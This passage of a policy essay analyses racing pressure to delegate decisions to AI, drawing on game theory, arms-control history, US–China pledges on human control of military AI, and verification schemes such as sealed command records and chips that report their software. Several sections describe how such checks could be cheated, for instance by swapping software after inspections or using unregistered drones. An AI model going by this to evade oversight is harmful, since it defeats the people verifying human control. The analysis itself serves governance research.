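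The benefit is larger if Birch knows in advance that Alder will be able to see what it does. If Birch prefers mutual review, it can then keep its reviewers with more confidence, because Alder won't think it has delegated. None of this would help in a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms in the field experiments mostly underestimated their competitors' use of AI, so publishing accurate adoption rates would tend to raise spending on it. But if managers overestimate how many competitors let AI make decisions, publishing the true share would remove a reason to hurry. A government that published only the adoption rate could unintentionally add to the pressure to delegate, because managers might assume that delegation rises with adoption.

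### Revealing safety tests

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. The warning doesn't directly disclose the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor that reads the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

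Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they are less likely to publish a warning. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a warning to publish do so, compared with 28% of the others. The competitor takes this into account and speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would publish that a warning would no longer be a good reason to speed up.

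Compulsory publication could provoke more racing than voluntary publication, because a warning that a laboratory had to publish would be stronger evidence of progress. In Ding's example, the competitor would speed up after every such warning. Letting laboratories report privately to defenders as well works better. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the example, the competitor speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

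In Ding's analysis, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk even though they sometimes speed up a rival. Such a laboratory would publish only if the protection outweighed the added danger. A laboratory that also gains publicity or a subsidy might publish even when the warning raises the overall risk.

Real events are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded a cybersecurity programme it had run since February. Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published benchmark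 results, so its competitors didn't need to infer its progress from the warning alone.

The evidence is clearer that news of progress can make a company hurry. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. However, that decision was about which problem to work on, not how much to delegate to AI.

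For insurers, a test's results matter more than the fact that it took place. If Birch published evidence that its system mishandled unusual claims, Alder would have a reason to keep testing its own. Excellent published results might lead Alder to delegate sooner, but that wouldn't be premature if the results were accurate, because Alder would have better grounds for trusting the technology.

### Revealing failures

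Publishing failures could slow delegation in two ways. Suppose Birch announces that it delegated, found too many errors and brought back its reviewers. Alder now knows that Birch isn't ahead, and it also has new evidence about the technology. If insurers reverse course 60% of the time when a system is unreliable and 10% of the time when it is reliable, Alder's confidence in the technology should fall from 0.7 to

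(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28.

With the payoffs used earlier, Alder would then lose 11.6 on average by delegating immediately. A reversal lowers both fear of the rival and trust in the technology.

The closest evidence is Krieger's finding, mentioned earlier, that drug companies become more likely to drop a project after a rival abandons a similar one. But bringing back reviewers is a smaller step than abandoning a drug, and insurers may blame a competitor's failure on bad management rather than AI. Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen firms how many companies had reversed their automation and checking whether those firms then delayed automating.

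Failures can also encourage a rival. If the leader in the earlier race suffered a setback that cut its lead from 0.4 to 0.08, and everyone knew it, the level of safety it could maintain would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. An insurer that announced a failure might likewise tempt competitors to go after its customers while it was weak.

Companies have little reason to volunteer news of their AI failures, so an industry body could collect reports and publish them without names. Alder would learn how often these systems go wrong but not that its rival Birch was in trouble, so it would be warned about the technology without being tempted to exploit Birch's trouble.

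### When openness calms a race

Openness is most likely to calm a race when it shows that a rival's fears are exaggerated. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race if it had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. But Khrushchev would have had to admit weakness to a stronger rival, which a state that relies on doubt about its strength wants to avoid. Disclosure may therefore be riskiest for the state that could do the most to calm its rival.

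For news about rivals to slow the race, the rivals must also be far apart, or a small lead must be worth little. Insurers may meet the second condition, since paying claims a day faster wins some customers but rarely the whole market. AI companies may meet neither condition, because several are close competitors and a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Publishing exactly how capable their unreleased models are could give each company more reason to cut corners.

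Lowering enmity would make the same disclosure less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues with a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the firms consider this use of the money 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to an effective 0.5. A known capability gap of 0.4 then allows safety of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Bova and colleagues also found that firms often had more reason to join the pledge once they knew each other's capabilities.

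Even a close race can slow if each rival keeps learning that the other is holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two AI firms that can either race or advance only as fast as safety research does. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain restraint. When it is high, they can, however late they learn of each other's progress. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if each firm can see the other's progress soon enough. For example, a firm that breaks the agreed pace might gain half a month's lead every month. If its rival notices after two months, the lead is one month. If the rival takes a year to notice, the lead is six months, which makes cheating much more tempting.

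In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals receive information once, before they choose. In the repeated contest, openness helps because each firm can respond to what the other does and knows that the other can respond too. Both results could be right about the same industry. A single announcement that two companies are nearly even might lead them to speed up, while regular evidence that both are holding back might prevent a race.

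Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment can't show whether such evidence calms people, because every participant could see the rival's moves. The researchers list transparency among the most important things to study next.

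## Can promises or inspections assure a rival that people still decide?

Evidence that one side is holding back can calm its rival only if the rival believes it. Birch's managers could tell Alder's that people still review every claim. But they would have the same reason to say this if it were false, because Birch benefits when Alder keeps its reviewers, whether or not Birch keeps its own.

### When talk is enough

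Cheap talk means messages that neither bind the sender nor directly change anyone's payoff. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it is especially weak in a stag hunt, because each hunter wants the other to go for the stag whatever he plans to do himself. But Baliga and Sjöström proved that cheap talk can cut the chance of a race from one to almost zero in their model, where a tiny doubt would otherwise lead every firm to delegate.

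Promises can't reassure a rival if they depend on firms that are eager to delegate early admitting it while all other firms claim peaceful intentions. An admission would provoke the rival, so eager firms would lie, and a race would follow whatever anyone said. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, firms choose between two messages, "Dove" and "Hawk", and the firms with moderate costs of delegating early say Hawk.

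Firms with the lowest costs say Dove because it is the message most likely to get the rival to keep its reviewers, and then they delegate. The great majority of firms have high costs. They also say Dove, and they keep their reviewers if the rival says Dove too. A few firms have costs in between, and would delegate if the rival delegates but keep their reviewers if the rival does. These firms care most about knowing what the rival will do, so they say Hawk to find out. Both firms keep their reviewers if both say Hawk, but both delegate if only one does.

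Once the middling firms have identified themselves, a gap in costs separates the sincere Doves from the liars, and, as before, the spiral can't cross it. A sincere Dove may still meet a liar, but the risk is small enough to accept.

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a firm loses *d* = 12 if it alone hasn't delegated and gains *m* if it alone has. Without talk, every firm delegates. These results come from solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for two values of *m*.

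| | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Would delegate whatever the rival does** | 5% | 0.2% |
| **Say Dove, then delegate** | 21% | 8% |
| **Say Hawk** | 15% | 2% |
| **Say Dove and mean it** | 64% | 90% |
| **Delegate in the end** | 44% | 12% |

Talk helps a great deal in both cases, but "almost zero" is hard to reach. The last figure falls to about 1% only if fewer than two firms in 100,000 are the kind that delegates regardless. The firms also have to share a rather strange code, and there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore each other's messages. Real people may need only a simpler code, since messages nearly eliminated the aggressive choice in Khan's experiment.

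Baliga and Sjöström match the types to historical leaders. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913 and apparently meant it, but Germany refused and the battleship race continued. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it, once he was convinced that it wouldn't take advantage of the United States. These cases illustrate what the types might look like but don't show how often talk works.

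Talk fails when moving first brings a large gain. If *m* is greater than a firm's cost, the firm wants to delegate even if it trusts its rival completely, so it will say whatever keeps the rival waiting. Baliga and Sjöström therefore don't apply their result to the outbreak of war in 1914, when each continental power thought striking first would bring a major advantage. They also point out that talk can't fix a faulty warning system. If Birch mistakes careful review for delegation one time in ten, a promise from Alder helps only if Birch trusts the promise more than its own observations.

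### Promises that would cost a cheat more

A promise is more convincing if a firm that meant to break it would be reluctant to make it. Andrew Kydd, whose model explained how an arms build-up can justifiably raise suspicion, later applied this idea to reassurance between states. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up those forces, so the announcement, once carried out, was evidence about Soviet aims.

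A costly signal can reassure a rival only if it costs a dishonest firm more than an honest one. Suppose Birch gives a large sum to charity to prove its sincerity. If Birch secretly plans to delegate, it may gain more from reassuring Alder than an honest Birch would, and so be willing to give more.

Birch could instead promise £500 to any customer whose claim it settles without a person's review. The promise costs nothing while Birch keeps its reviewers. If secretly dropping the review saves £20 a claim, cheating is unprofitable when the chance of having to pay is above 4%. The possibility that a single employee will talk to a newspaper could be enough to create that chance. The promise changes Alder's belief about Birch because it makes delegating less profitable for Birch.

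### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before.

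The Edge Singapore reports that Sullivan also said nobody had been worried that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. The promise therefore required little change from either side, and a government with secret plans to do so could have made it too. Suppose an American analyst thought there was a 5% chance that China had such plans, and that China would make the promise 80% of the time if it did and 95% of the time if it didn't. The promise should lower the analyst's estimate only from 5% to about 4.2%.

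China's earlier reluctance makes the promise a little more informative. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 countries had adopted a non-binding plan at a summit in Seoul two months earlier, and that China was not among them. A government that turns down some promises probably thinks about the ones it accepts. But the Seoul text covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, while the Biden-Xi sentence covers only the decision to use them. A state could keep that promise and still use AI to warn its leaders that missiles were on the way. The officers in Perimeter's bunker would arguably have kept the promise too, even though they had almost no means of checking the machine's reports.

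The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. Under it, states should test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. It isn't legally binding, provides for no inspections and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) refers to a 2023 framework, apparently this one, that 54 other countries support. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, so it can do little to reassure the United States about the rivals that worry it most. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries signed at a summit in Spain (RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing*, 2026).

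The latest promise is also the vaguest. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent's description of it also varied. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should start without a human being involved.

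Under the last version, a general who orders an air campaign satisfies the agreement even if software then picks a thousand targets. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A Chinese planner would also have to weigh Bessent's words against Hegseth's January memo, which put speed first and which the Pentagon has been carrying out.

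Vague promises can still be a useful start. CNAS suggests that officials meet to work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice, and then extend the talks to conventional weapons. Agreed definitions would make violations easier to see, so a state would have more to lose by breaking its promise. CNAS also acknowledges that China has a poor record of keeping earlier promises, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.

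### The same drone, with or without a person

A government can use satellites to count a rival's missiles, but not to check whether people still make the decisions. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, explain that a permitted weapon may differ only slightly from a forbidden one. A remotely controlled drone may already be able to find, track and rank targets while it waits for a person's signal to attack. Removing the need for that signal could be as simple as changing a setting.

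A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But around 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). Inspectors would therefore have to examine the software, which armed forces would consider far too intrusive. Even if an inspection went ahead and found nothing wrong, a technician could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

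The person's role is also hard to verify. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an inspector can confirm that an officer has formal authority by watching her press a button. To know whether she has real authority, the inspector must also find out what she knew, how long she had to decide and how often she refuses. Birch would face the same difficulty if it invited Alder's managers to visit, because they could watch handlers approve claims without learning whether the handlers had read them.

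### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a trade-off between transparency and security keeps states from limiting their weapons, even when doing so would save them money. A state could prove that it was complying by opening its territory to inspectors, so they argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare. But inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

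In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. Suppose a build-up costs 1 per period and has a 10% chance of succeeding, which would bring a gain of 100. Keeping to an agreement is worth 20 more than having no agreement. The cheat loses that 20 if the other state detects the build-up, or if it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons. Ignoring the small discount for delay, cheating brings 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 and puts at risk

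20 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*),

where *τ* is the chance of detecting a build-up that hasn't yet succeeded. The agreement deters cheating only if *τ* is at least 39%. If satellites and spies would detect 20% of such build-ups, the states need inspectors.

Suppose inspectors would raise *τ* to 60%. The watching state gets 50 from the agreement and would get 45 from attacking. What the inspectors learn would raise the value of an attack to 55, so the watching state would do better to attack after they report. The inspected state can foresee this and refuses to let them in, even if it has nothing to hide.

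Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he expected the United States to use them to help overthrow him, and he never convinced the world that he had ended his weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure about Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

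Delegation makes the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access will show whether a state is arming. But a state that delegates decisions to software could open every base, expose its weaknesses and still leave its rival unsure what the drones would do in a war.

### Counting people instead of reading code

On-site inspections could be more informative if inspectors looked for signs of human work. If each drone needs three operators, a force with 600 drones and 200 trained operators can fly only about 66 at once by hand. Inspectors can establish this limit from barracks, training records and control stations without reading any code. Altmann suggests similar clues from the battlefield, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the operators could control.

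The same method would suit insurers. If Birch receives 10,000 claims a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes, it needs 2,500 hours a month, or about 18 handlers working 140 hours each. An auditor who finds only four handlers knows that most claims get little attention. If the auditor finds 18, Birch could still be telling them to click "approve" without reading, but it would save very little. Employing enough handlers is therefore fairly convincing evidence that they review the claims.

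Staff numbers can show whether a force or firm has enough people to make decisions now, but not whether it would keep relying on them. An army with plenty of operators could switch its drones to autonomous mode on the first day of a war, and would have a reason to if the enemy began jamming its radio links. Inspectors might notice the preparations, though. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under computer control, and that a large test programme would be hard to hide.

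### Sealed records of human decisions

Nobody can verify in advance that a weapon will wait for a person to decide, so Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether it did. Their scheme has changed little since 2013.

When an operator orders an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might come from physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The state keeps this record. A computer then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

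A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time of the command. The station sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. International inspectors collect the stored hashes from time to time. Months later, they choose some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and ask for the full records. If a record still produces the original hash, nobody has changed it since the attack.

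A valid set of records shows that a command came before the shot and that the weapon was in contact with a registered control station, but not that the record was accurate when the station made it. Software could issue the command while the operator's hands rested on the controls, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that tying a command to a particular person is difficult. Inspectors could still use the video and timings to spot an operator who approved targets too quickly to have studied them, such as forty in two minutes. The proposed treaty would require commanders to identify legitimate targets without relying on a machine's assessment.

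Random checks would catch frequent cheating more easily than rare cheating. If 20 of 1,000 attacks took place without a human command and inspectors examined 50, they would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 20. With only two such attacks, the chance would be about 10%. A state could also use unregistered drones, or claim it had lost the relevant records in the fighting.

Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record remote attacks and the necessary software is in wide use. For drones that destroy themselves on impact, the control station would store both codes. But nobody has yet built and tested the whole system, and Altmann calls for a systematic study of how states might cheat. The scheme also requires a working link at the moment of attack, so it would forbid autonomous drones when signals are jammed, which is when armies in Ukraine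 have found them most useful. Gubrud and Altmann would allow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles, where people can't react in time.

The greatest weakness may be the delay, since armed forces would release records only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps a year after an attack. The records could show that a rival had kept its promise in its last war, but a commander who fears a surprise attack wants to know whether the rival will keep it in the next war.

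### Chips that report what they run

A newer idea is to build verification into AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could let others verify what the chip has run and will run. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

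Such a chip might prove that a weapon's computer runs an approved program, and that this program will not attack without an authorised operator's code. Replacing the software after an inspection would no longer work if the chip reported the change or blocked the new version. But the chip would not prove that a person had decided on each attack. An officer could enter the code for every target on a list without considering each one, and a second machine that had obtained the code could enter it too.

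Rivals would also have to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two encryption standards. China would hardly accept an American chip as proof, nor would the United States accept a Chinese one. The device could pass everything through two processors, one from each side, and shut down if their outputs differ. Alternatively, both sides could design the chip together and justify every choice. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take much longer.

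Inspectors would also need to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if somebody had tampered with 1,000, but less than a 10% chance if somebody had tampered with 100. Sampling at this rate is a reasonable defence against secretly training a large AI model, which takes many chips, but a poor one against tampering with a few dozen drones.

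Monitoring computing power is similarly biased towards detecting large systems. An international body could register factories, chips and data centres, and national intelligence agencies could look for secret ones. Aarne and Petrie expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain available. An insurer's claims system or a drone's targeting software might run on that amount, so monitoring would reveal almost nothing about who makes the decisions.

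Measuring computing power suits AI research better. A company that runs thousands of AI researchers day and night needs many chips, and a pause might be visible in how it uses them. Such measurements could therefore help verify the joint slowdown on which Anthropic's conditional promise depends. They would need to distinguish AI agents doing research from the same agents serving customers, which probably requires chips that report what they run as well as how heavily they are used.

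### Measures that need no proof

Some measures reduce the damage from suspicion without showing whether a rival has delegated decisions to AI. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments confirmed the plans, but the Chinese statement gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

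A hotline is meant to clear up misunderstandings. When Birch misread Alder's faster payments, the trouble lasted because Alder's managers never found out about the mistake. If Birch had called to ask whether Alder had stopped reviewing claims, the managers would at least have known that Birch was worried. Armed forces could use a hotline to explain that a patrol boat rammed a ship because of a software fault. That explanation is weak evidence by itself, since a government that ordered the collision would also blame the software, so a call works best if the caller offers something the other side can check. The other side also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

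Governments could settle some questions before an accident. CNAS asks what should happen when an autonomous ship from one country collides with one from another. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. The new agreement might require autonomous boats to keep their distance, or to carry a signal showing that nobody is aboard. Each side could see a breach of such rules from outside, without inspecting the other's software.

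Advance notice of tests would help in a similar way. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Notice of a large exercise with autonomous drones could prevent the same mistake. But it would also reveal that the country giving notice has such drones, and a close rival might speed up its own programme in response.

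Publishing testing standards carries less risk of this kind, because a standard sets how reliable a system must be without revealing how capable it is. If China could read how many errors the United States tolerates in a system before fielding it, it might worry less about reckless deployment. The American directive on autonomous weapons is already public, but its value as reassurance depends on whether officials follow it. Outsiders have a reason to doubt that they will, because Hegseth created a board to waive requirements not set by law.

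### What competitors may tell each other

Firms can use outside auditors to avoid much of the trade-off between transparency and security. An auditor can see Birch's files and staff numbers and publish only a conclusion, so Alder learns that people decide but not what Birch pays for claims or how often it makes mistakes. For this to work, Alder has to trust an auditor whom Birch pays.

The auditor could even test whether handlers really make the decisions by secretly adding 50 claims to the queue for which the system's recommendation is plainly wrong. If handlers correct 45 of them, they are evidently reading the files. If they correct only five, the system is deciding, whatever Birch's rules require. The auditor would have to repeat the test without notice, since Birch could tell its handlers to be careful during a scheduled one.

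Alder and Birch might prefer to agree directly to keep their reviewers until month 42, the date that suits them both. Competition law would probably prevent this. The European Union's main treaty rule on cartels specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust further, and exchanging plans had removed their uncertainty about whether a competitor would use it.

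That uncertainty makes Alder hurry. Competition authorities protect such uncertainty because it usually benefits customers, as faster payments might here. But European law allows some restrictive agreements if customers get a fair share of the benefits, so an agreement on testing standards that prevents wrongful refusals might be acceptable. An agreement on a date would be much harder to defend.

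Private conversations between rivals about future plans carry the most legal risk. Firms take less risk if they make genuine announcements to customers or give past figures to an industry body that publishes only totals. Alder would not learn Birch's plans for next year in confidence either way, but an industry total could still correct an exaggerated belief about how many insurers have delegated decisions to AI.

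### Making early delegation pay less

Audits, hotlines and sealed records mainly change what rivals believe. Laws and liability change what a firm gains by delegating early, so they can work even where more accurate beliefs would not. In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, a firm gets 1.5 if it delegates alone, 1 if both review, 0 if both delegate, and −1 if it reviews alone. An expected penalty for delegating, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, would be subtracted from both payoffs for delegating.

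| Expected penalty | Delegating alone | Both delegating | Alder's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.5 | 0 | Delegate whatever Birch does |
| **0.7** | 0.8 | −0.7 | Delegate only if Birch is more than 40% likely to have delegated |
| **1.2** | 0.3 | −1.2 | Review whatever Birch does |

A moderate penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Alder's suspicion of Birch, which made no difference before, now determines what Alder does, so audits and other evidence about Birch become useful. A larger penalty makes suspicion irrelevant again, because reviewing is then the better choice whatever Birch does. A weak law and a weak audit might therefore work together even if neither would be enough alone.

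Existing laws impose such penalties unevenly. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for cases such as contracts that require it. Even then, they can usually demand that a person intervene. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The court thus considered who really made the decision rather than who formally issued it. By the same reasoning, Birch might be in breach if its handlers approved a ranked list without reading it, even if the company never formally removed its reviewers.

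The EU's AI Act goes further and requires that people be able to understand, supervise and override high-risk systems. It also requires measures against over-trusting a machine. But a 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In insurance, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a system that pays home and pet claims would probably not be covered. California has had a narrower rule since January 2025. Health insurers there may not let AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, because a qualified professional has to make that decision.

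Liability works without anyone proving how a decision was made. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If Alder must pay for every wrongful refusal, plus a penalty for the customer's trouble, delegating to an unreliable system costs more whether or not a rival has done it. A reliable system leads to few such payments, so liability discourages premature delegation more than it discourages delegation in general, whereas a ban on automated decisions covers reliable and unreliable systems alike.

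New EU rules treat software as a product and hold its maker liable for defects. They apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and cover injuries and damaged property, but not the purely financial loss of a customer whose claim an insurer wrongly refuses. Customers also sue only when they notice an error. The courts will put little pressure on an insurer whose system overpays, or refuses claims that people are too tired to dispute.

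Armed forces face no equivalent, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and no court can fine both the United States and China for delegating too early. Baliga and Sjöström likewise regard arms treaties as cheap talk when nobody can enforce them. A country can still reduce what it loses by waiting for a person to decide. For example, it can move its missiles onto submarines, where a first strike can't easily destroy them, without having to believe anything its rival says.
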